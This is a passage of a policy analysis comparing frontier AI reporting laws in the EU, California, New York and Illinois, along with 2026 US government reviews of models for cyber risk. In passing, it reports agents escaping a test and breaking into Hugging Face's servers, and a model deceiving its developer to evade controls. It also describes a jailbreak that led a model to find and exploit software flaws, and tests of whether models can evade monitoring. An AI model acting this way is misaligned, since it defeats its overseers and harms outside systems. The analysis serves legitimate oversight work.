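Officials also need a way to reach models that the filter leaves out. Examining models that did surprisingly well on public tests for the compute they used would work better than picking a few at random. In the example with the outdated filter, 30 random examinations among the other 900 models would have only about a 16% chance of including any of the five dangerous ones. The regulator should also be able to bring a model that did surprisingly well under the law by a reasoned decision. Developers could object that such decisions make the law less predictable, so they should be able to challenge them.

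Kaplan's own proposal combines several measures and focuses on the models inside companies. It would keep loss as an early warning and add a general ability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working within the companies would check the figures, which would partly address evasion. Lorica also thinks AI's share of the work of developing new models deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance scores. These measures would be too demanding for a first filter, but they are reasonable for a handful of companies that a spending or compute trigger has already picked out.

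Specialised biology tools need a separate threshold because they can be dangerous even when trained with a small fraction of the compute used for a frontier model. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data that was a thousand times lower than its general one. Lowering the threshold for one field covers far fewer harmless models than lowering it for all AI, but someone must first identify the field as dangerous.

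## Which AI developers must report to governments under current law?

As of December 2026, Europe and the United States have four laws that require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report on their models' dangers. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027. All four identify these models mainly by training compute, and the American laws also use revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties.

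| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or chosen by the Commission | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue line for full duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
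| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Officials can evaluate models | None required | None required | Yearly audit |
| Who can seek or impose the main fines | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Largest main fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

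All three American laws require developers to report an incident to the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Europe's rules for systemic risk

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Such a risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. For example, an advanced model that unfairly rejected job applicants from one ethnic group could arguably pose a systemic risk if thousands of employers relied on it, even if it caused no deaths.

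Under the legal text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, a model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capability or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can therefore include a model that took little compute to train but turned out to be powerful.

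A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. It can argue at the same time that its model does not pose a systemic risk, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that argument has to rest on what the model can do. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, whereas OSHA had to show that benzene was dangerous. This reversal is easier to defend here because legislators wrote it into the law, and because a developer that loses the argument has to test and report on its model but does not have to withdraw it.

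According to *EU AI Act*, an online compliance guide, these developers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the Commission's AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. A package of amendments took effect a few days earlier, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but the National Law Review reports that it left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable.

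The AI Office can now demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, according to AI Tech Connect. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can also call for measures to reduce it and fine a developer that refuses. The Act requires more evidence to call for these measures than to request information, as the American chemicals law did. It does not repeat this test for the Commission's strongest power, having a model restricted or recalled, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

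The Act's main gap is models that only their developer can use. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act covers only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research and development before then. A developer could work with a very powerful model internally for months without the Act applying to it.

### Four named risks and a search for others

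The Act requires a developer to assess systemic risks but does not list them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. The code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

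That chapter names four systemic risks that a signatory must assess for every model in the category:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

Signatories must also look for other risks. They start from the broad types of harm in the Act, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights, and consider what they know about the model, how people use similar models and what has gone wrong before. They then decide which of these risks are systemic. The Code's examples include risks of major accidents, risks to public mental health and the concentration of power.

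By naming specific risks, the Code partly solves the circular problem of needing evidence of a danger before being allowed to look for it. A developer must run the biological tests even if it has seen no sign of biological ability in its model, because the Code treats the evidence about advanced models in general as enough to justify testing each one.

The open-ended search is harder to enforce. Suppose a developer holds two workshops on possible harms, writes up 30 ideas and dismisses all of them. An official can check that the workshops took place and read the reasons for each dismissal, but can't easily show that a competent team would have found a 31st. The search is still useful because the developer has to write down its reasons, which a regulator can later compare with what happened.

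The Code also requires outside evaluation in many cases. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing European and American rules, describes independent evaluations of models and reviews of their security. The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines for them. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of the model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

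### California's narrower definition

California Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). SB 53 covers only "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

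The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a lot of well-documented harm. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write messages that cheat 600,000 people out of $2,000 each. The victims lose $1.2 billion, but the case probably falls outside the definition because the losses come from many separate frauds and the gang directs the model. SB 53 deals mostly with potential risks and leaves many known ones to other laws.

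The definition also excludes information publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". This is a test of marginal risk with a sensible baseline. A developer can defend its model by showing that a textbook gives the same dangerous advice, but not by showing that a rival's model does.

Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". They must publish basic facts about each new frontier model when releasing it, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It must also publish and follow a safety plan (the statute calls it a frontier AI framework), and summarise its risk assessments for each new frontier model. Normally every three months, it must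 send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

The plan must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous and what it does then, but the company chooses the answers. The state can enforce these safety practices by penalising the company for breaking its own promises. It could easily prove that a developer broke a promise of 300 hours of outside testing, but would struggle to prove that it broke a promise of "appropriate" testing. SB 53 discourages companies from quietly weakening a plan by requiring them to publish any material change and their reasons within 30 days.

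Earlier versions were stricter. One draft, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required developers to get yearly outside audits from 2030. The committee later reported that amendments had cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some reportable incidents to those that cause harm.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a set of amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text omits the ban in the legislature's original version on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments also replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue threshold, and cut the maximum penalties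 from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk word for word but gives officials more resources and authority. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office and must file a statement of who owns and runs them. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file and can write rules that require more information.

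New York also makes it much harder for developers to delay reporting an incident. California gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers an incident, while New York gives 72 hours, which can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company that spends two weeks investigating a suspected incident might still be on time in California but would probably be late in New York.

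LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Illinois bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same risk definition and thresholds, with a 72-hour deadline like New York's. Its main addition is a yearly audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on its findings. The developer must give the auditor the unredacted documents and publish a version of the auditor's report within 30 days.

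The auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law and followed its own plan, not whether the plan was good enough. A careful developer that misses one of its own strict targets could receive a worse report than a careless one that set none. Still, the auditor sees evidence that the public doesn't and must describe any significant departures from the rules.

Dunne (2026) reads the three state laws as deliberately coordinated, with California contributing transparency requirements, New York an oversight office and Illinois an audit requirement. The laws share their main definitions, so a developer can prepare much of the same material for all three, but any gap in those definitions also appears in all three.

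### When is a risk "foreseeable"?

SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal use, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position could have anticipated it, even if it was unlikely. A risk is material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. Neither term has a numerical threshold. Suppose a developer's tests suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will help someone kill 1,000 people. The danger is foreseeable because the tests revealed it. Most people would probably call it material too, but a lawyer could point to the 99.9% chance each year that this won't happen, and a court would have to decide.

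New York's earlier bill had a narrower test. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. On a natural reading, that would exclude almost every rare catastrophe, because an event with a 1% chance isn't probable. New York adopted California's wording in the amended law.

The EU's "reasonably foreseeable" is close in meaning to California's "foreseeable". Both exclude unspecified possibilities but can include hazards demonstrated in tests or inferred from a clear trend. The EU definition also mentions "actual" effects, so it includes known risks as well as potential ones.

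The California and European rules differ more clearly when the evidence is inconclusive. If a developer's biology tests are too crude to show whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, the developer might argue in California that it has found no foreseeable and material risk. The European Code would require it to keep assessing the risk whatever the tests found, because biological weapons are on the Code's list of risks to assess.

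Which developers have to report depends mostly on compute and revenue, not on any of these phrases. The definition of risk determines what a safety plan has to cover, which incidents count and whether a public statement about danger is false. A developer can be required to publish a report without anyone having shown that its particular model is risky.

The common argument for monitoring seems to require someone to identify a known or potential risk first. Legislators identified one for frontier models as a group. California's legislature found that advanced AI systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks" unless developers took reasonable precautions, and it mentioned hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The laws treat frontier models as one category of product, as drug laws do with new medicines. Unlike a drug company, though, an AI developer can release its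 model without waiting for approval.

### Two invented developers

Suppose a company called Alder trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and had $300 million in revenue last year. Another company, Birch, trains one with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and had $800 million. Both sell their models in Europe and California.

Alder trained its model with five times the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU presumes that the model has systemic risk. If training took 100 days at a steady rate, the model passed the threshold on day 20. But Alder's two weeks to notify the Commission began earlier because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, developers can know in advance that they will pass the threshold. Alder may have had to notify the Commission before training began.

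Alder can try to leave the category by showing that its model is much weaker than the best ones. That argument would be reasonable if its methods were ordinary, but it would fail if Alder trained its models as efficiently as Anthropic does. If Alder stays in the category and breaks the rules, the maximum fine is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its revenue ($9 million).

Alder has no duties under SB 53 because its model used half the compute needed to count as a frontier model. If Alder uses another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, California adds that to the original training compute. The total is then 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes Alder a frontier developer. It must publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents. But SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the Attorney General could not seek them against Alder if it ignored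 these duties.

Birch has full duties in both Europe and California. In Europe, it must notify the Commission, evaluate its model and manage systemic risks. In California, it must publish and follow a safety plan, summarise its risk assessments and send the regular reports on internal use. The largest European fine would be $24 million, or 3% of revenue. A violation in California would cost it at most $1 million, about half a day's revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would also hurt Birch's reputation, but the fine alone is a weak deterrent for a company of this size.

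The same model can also have different compute totals under the two legal systems. Europe's count includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, while SB 53 mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. If Birch used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 3 × 10²⁵ to generate the data, the total would be above 10²⁶ under the European method and probably below it under California's.

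SB 53 also has a gap for companies much larger than Birch. Its duties apply to frontier models, so a company with one model above 10²⁶ FLOP does not have to publish a transparency report for another model below that threshold, however capable it is. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, considering whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. The legislature would have to pass any changes.

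### Which incidents must a developer report?

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The next two count only if they result in death or injury: loss of control over a model, and unauthorised access to a model's weights or their theft. The fourth is a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

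California's rule on stolen weights is badly timed because the reporting deadline doesn't begin until somebody gets hurt. If a criminal group steals a frontier model, it may have made hundreds of copies by then. A developer that has signed the European Code has to report such a theft within five days, while officials may still be able to warn likely targets.

OpenAI's agents may have exposed another gap in July 2026, when they escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Nobody reported deaths or injuries, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion, which leaves only the deception category. A prosecutor could argue that the agents had evaded OpenAI's controls in a way that revealed a greater danger. OpenAI could reply that breaking through network security isn't the same as deceiving the developer, or that the incident did not materially increase the risk of a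 catastrophe. These arguments would not arise if the models involved fell below the 10²⁶ threshold, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has suggested.

California's law may therefore not have required anyone to report the year's most informative AI safety incident. New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. A better definition of a reportable incident would include any case where a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, whether or not anyone is hurt. Airlines similarly report near misses because these can reveal the cause of a crash before it happens.

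### The first year of SB 53

The public can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025) and the state won't publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. The reports are kept secret because they may describe weaknesses that others could exploit, but this leaves outsiders with very little evidence of what officials have learned from the reports or done with them.

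The most detailed assessment so far is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others. It finds that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have become "serious, documented concerns". This strengthens the case for a reporting law but doesn't show that SB 53 works. OpenAI, for example, published its findings about the July break-in, so the public did not need SB 53 to learn about it.

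Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. They want California to do more to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These contributors know the subject well, but their approval of SB 53 is not entirely independent because their new employers have a stake in the law.

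Some critics think the law does far too little. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that it sets no minimum standard for safety plans and gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies follow them, so the Attorney General has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

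The text of SB 53 mostly supports this complaint. Singer and colleagues describe a system in which companies manage the risks and government bodies verify their claims, but the Office of Emergency Services mainly receives and reviews what companies send it. The law gives it no power to inspect a laboratory or test a model, which makes the protections for whistleblowers more important. A developer may not punish employees responsible for safety who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public, and a large developer must offer them an anonymous way to report internally.

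Illinois's audits could fill part of the gap, but the first are not due until 2028, so nobody yet knows whether enough qualified auditors exist or how much they will find. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

Other critics doubt that laws like these address the right problem. An article from the American Enterprise Institute objected to an earlier version of the RAISE Act, arguing that the real danger in weapons is access to the materials, not AI. Controls on dangerous materials are worth having, and for some weapons they may do more good than monitoring a model. But the objection doesn't apply to cyberattacks, which require little more than a computer and an internet connection.

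A more recent report from the same think tank, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), is more favourable. In it, John Bailey compares the three state laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The two positions are compatible, since the earlier bill demanded more than the laws that passed. Even so, a think tank that usually favours light regulation now accepts a legal duty to disclose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety plans and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

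One reason for this agreement may be that the duty adds little to leading companies' work. California's legislature noted that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily. If so, the public may also have learned little new about them from SB 53. The law's larger effect would be to keep them publishing these plans when competition gets harder, but one year is too short to tell whether it does.

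### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has no general reporting law for frontier developers and has relied on voluntary agreements instead. Its AI Security Institute tests some of the world's most capable models with their developers' consent. British officials have therefore probably learned more about what these models can do than California officials have, despite having less legal power. However, a developer that expected embarrassing results could refuse the tests.

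Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with regulators before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. This requirement applies regardless of how much compute the model used. The assessment covers political content as well as dangers to users. Because companies must pass it before release, it is closer to a restriction than anything in the American laws. The 2023 rules do not apply to a model that the company never offers to the public, so they would not have covered a test like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

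## What happened when the US government reviewed AI models for cyber risk in 2026?

The US federal government has no reporting law like California's, but in 2026 it began reviewing frontier models for their ability to hack. In less than six weeks, it went from testing models by agreement to issuing an order that took two of them off the market. Every step addressed cyberattacks except the last, a set of company promises about frontier AI in general.

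| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Power | Public evidence of the risk | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Agreed to test models from three companies | Monitoring by consent | Hazard demonstrated in tests | The companies, by refusing |
| 2 June | Ordered a voluntary review framework | Monitoring by consent | Hazard demonstrated in tests | The companies, by refusing |
| 12 June | Required a licence for foreigners to use Anthropic's newest models | Restriction | Tests of an earlier model, but no specifics about the new ones | Anthropic and its customers, in court |
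| 26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Restriction by request | No published government finding | OpenAI, by refusing |
| About 1 August | Finished the review framework | Unclear, because the text is secret | No published government finding | Outsiders could sue only to see the text |
| 29 September | Published six companies' safety promises | Self-regulation | Harm that had occurred | The companies, by not signing |

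### From Mythos to an executive order

In April, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find highly complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of these flaws. The model also succeeded in AISI's simulated network attacks, so there was public evidence of a hazard demonstrated in tests before the government acted.

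On 5 May, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their new models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements earlier. The tests were voluntary and no company had to withdraw a product, so the evidence about Mythos was more than enough to justify them.

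The White House was also drafting an executive order. Some officials compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", which suggests approval before release, as with medicines. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that Trump had heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days of early access to new models, and the final order cut this to 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the May draft had already ruled out mandatory licensing.

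Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would consult other officials and then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government early access to it and help choose "trusted partners", such as power companies, to receive it early. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

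The order allows government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. News reports often described the 30 days as a review before release, but the order sets no minimum and does not mention the date of public release. A developer that handed over its model one day before sending it to a bank would comply with the order's wording.

The benchmark doesn't depend on training compute, but it covers only cyber risk, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses and poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

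### The export-control letter

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the general public. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so it cut off access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm advised companies to search their own software for anything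 that called the two models, because even an American company with no foreign staff could lose access.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and officials had provided only verbal evidence. The officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

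On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with its tests and computing power to run them. According to CyberScoop, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the executive order had ruled out requiring approval.

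### Was the danger real?

The general danger was real, because Mythos Preview had shown what such a model could do without safeguards, and criminals would have liked to use it. But the letter was about Fable 5, and the case against that model depended on whether the Amazon technique gave people abilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If these results are right, the technique added almost no risk, and denying foreigners access to Fable 5 did not keep this ability from them.

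Anthropic also argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because every developer's safeguards have some weakness of this kind. A finding that applies to nearly every model also provides very little information about any one of them. Suppose 1% of models are dangerous, and testers can find a narrow jailbreak in 95% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the rest. Finding one in a model raises the probability that it is dangerous from 1% to about 1.05%.

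These results come from a company defending its own product, and the government has not published its side. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the letter, so its agreement would be significant, but this is Anthropic's account. Officials may also have feared that somebody would extend the technique into a much broader one. On the public evidence, officials were right about the danger of unrestricted Mythos-class models and probably raised a false alarm about this jailbreak.

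Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how severe a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Officials would need to check the scores themselves, since developers have an interest in low ones.

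### Was the process justified?

Two days before the letter, Anthropic had asked Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones, according to Quartz (2026). After the letter, it repeated that the government should have this power, but under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Anthropic therefore accepted that officials might sometimes need to stop a release, but objected to how they had stopped this one.

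The letter's legal basis was doubtful. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis in the public record, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

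It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can extract some of the technology by training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with great effort, and the rules still don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

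Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging agencies in court, so a challenger has fewer arguments than a chemical company fighting the EPA. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were legal.

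Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision either, and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Courts usually give officials more discretion on national security, but it is odd that the EPA's quail test needed a fuller public explanation than the loss of a product that, by Anthropic's count, had hundreds of millions of users.

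The best defence of the letter is that officials may have needed to act quickly. If the jailbreak had been as serious as they feared, attackers could have used it that weekend, and Congress could not have passed a law in time. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* makes the general point that new abilities appear faster than agencies can write rules. This is a good reason to let officials act before explaining, but a weaker one for keeping the restriction for more than two weeks without publishing an explanation, since the tests Anthropic describes compare a handful of models on a few tasks.

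The government's choice of powers made the problem worse. Its monitoring was voluntary, while its compulsory restrictions were very blunt. When the Amazon report arrived, officials had no power like the EPA's to order tests, so they couldn't make Anthropic examine the jailbreak and report back within a few days. They could only ask the company to do so or impose export controls.

### A request to OpenAI

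On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had requested the limited release after it showed them the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

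Critics from different political camps concluded that the voluntary system was in practice a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technological progress, calls it "de facto involuntary". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer.

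The evidence for this is circumstantial. No threat against OpenAI has become public, and the company described the limited release as a short-term step towards a wider one. But OpenAI received the request two weeks after the government had forced its main rival to withdraw two models, and it would have been reckless to assume it could safely refuse. OpenAI was uncomfortable with the arrangement. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* asks for a consistent, repeatable approach and objects to "an undefined federal process".

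A request can be harder to contest than an order. Anthropic's customer could challenge the letter in court because it was a legal document with stated grounds. A customer waiting for GPT-5.6 had no such document to challenge, because the decision was formally OpenAI's. The public also could not judge whether 12 days of limited release had made anyone safer.

### The secret framework

The administration finished its review framework around 1 August but did not publish it, so outsiders have only general descriptions. Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, says in *The Many Open Questions* that not publishing the framework leaves it unclear which models it covers, who has seen it and whether participating developers may still share their models with other governments. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*,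 describes the framework as applying to certain models whose code is not public. If so, it would leave out open-weight models, even though the best of them are only months behind closed models at hacking.

Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that published Allen's account, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. More than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked for the framework's release, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes them from the government's own index:

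- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft executive order, which the government cited as the record of its legal authority
- 28 emails and letters, totalling 46 pages, that told AI companies which partners could have early access.

The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and also relied on commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

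Some secrecy is sensible. Attackers could use a published hacking benchmark to learn which abilities to look for in a model, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. A list of the organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would help anyone who wanted to steal the tool. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the government's collection of model details and threat data could attract attackers.

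Protect Democracy asked for the framework, the partners' names, the legal authority and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, but not for the benchmark. Examiners keep their questions secret but still publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the way to appeal. The government could similarly publish who decides whether a model is covered, how long a review lasts and what a developer can do if it disagrees. If the seven-page framework mixes such rules with sensitive details, officials could black out those details.

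It is harder to decide whether to publish the partners' names. Secrecy protects the partners from thieves, but it also makes favouritism difficult to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who lets one political party use a new model before an election and denies it to the other. A congressional committee or a judge could check the list in private, which would guard against favouritism without revealing the names to attackers.

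### Promises in place of rules

According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September and published the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an agreement signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to maintain strong internal controls over their frontier models, let independent auditors check them and have their boards oversee the work. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the public evidence included actual harm.

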